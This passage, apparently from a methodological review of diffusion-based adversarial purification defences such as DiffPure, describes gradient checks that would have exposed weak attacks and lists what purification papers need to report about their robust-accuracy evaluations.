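The other standard warning signs would probably not have revealed the problem either. Even with a poor gradient, an iterative attack can outperform a single-step attack, beat random guessing, and succeed on more images as the perturbation limit grows.

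### Checks that would have worked

Comparing the adjoint gradient with the exact one would have been the most direct test. Lee and Kim could fit 20 denoising steps into the memory of one graphics card, so a developer can shorten the purifier to that length and compute its gradient both ways with the same noise. For PGD, the most relevant measure is how often the two gradients' signs agree. Agreement on about half of the colour values would be no better than chance. Larger denoising steps increase the adjoint method's error, so the developer should repeat the comparison at several step sizes.

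A second check works on the full purifier and needs no extra memory. With the noise ξ fixed, the purifier is an ordinary function, and a correct gradient g should predict how the error changes when the image moves a short distance h in any direction v:

L(x + h·v, ξ) − L(x − h·v, ξ) ≈ 2h·vᵀg

Computing the left side requires two purifications. A sensible first choice for v is the sign of g, the direction PGD would take. If the error rises much less than predicted, the attack is following a bad gradient. This check would also reveal a gradient that leaves out part of the defence, as happened with MimicDiffusion's guidance.

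Lee and Kim reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 62.93% using a surrogate with only four denoising steps, so a crude surrogate attack would have been enough to cast doubt on the published figure.

The DiffPure paper already reported that robust accuracy dropped by almost 31 points when the denoising became deterministic. That was a reason to test whether the randomness had weakened the attack.

### What a purification paper needs to state

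Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image for a full-gradient attack on DiffPure. At that rate, attacking 512 images would take one graphics card more than six days. The audio purifier takes up to 54 seconds per recording, so even a BPDA attack that runs it 160 times could take about 2.4 hours per recording if the runs are not parallel.

These costs explain why researchers use small samples and short attacks, but readers can allow for such limits only if the paper states them. A robust accuracy is interpretable if the paper gives the following:

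- How the attacker computed the gradient, which parts of the defence it passed through, and how the researchers checked it. DiffPure's adjoint gradient was inaccurate, and the original attack on MimicDiffusion had no usable gradient at all.
- The number and size of the attack steps, the number of random runs per step, and the result of a longer attack. Chen and colleagues first reported 53.52% for DiffPure and later 44.53%, apparently because they changed these settings.
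- Results under both PGD+EOT and AutoAttack, with the lower one as the headline figure. FreqPure's two results differ by 18 points.
- The number of test images and an interval that reflects the choice of images. DiffAttack's published percentages fit a sample of 128 better than the stated 512.
- How many purifications decide each result, how they are combined, whether the final image gets fresh noise, and the clean accuracy under the same rule. DiffHammer and DiffBreak appear to have given attacked images many more chances to fail than clean ones.
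- The exact version of each defence, including its noise level and number of denoising steps. ADBM led a five-step version of DiffPure by more than five points, but the published version by only two.
- The source of every baseline figure and the attack that produced it. One table overstated DiffPure's robustness by ten points, and another listed PGD results as AutoAttack results.
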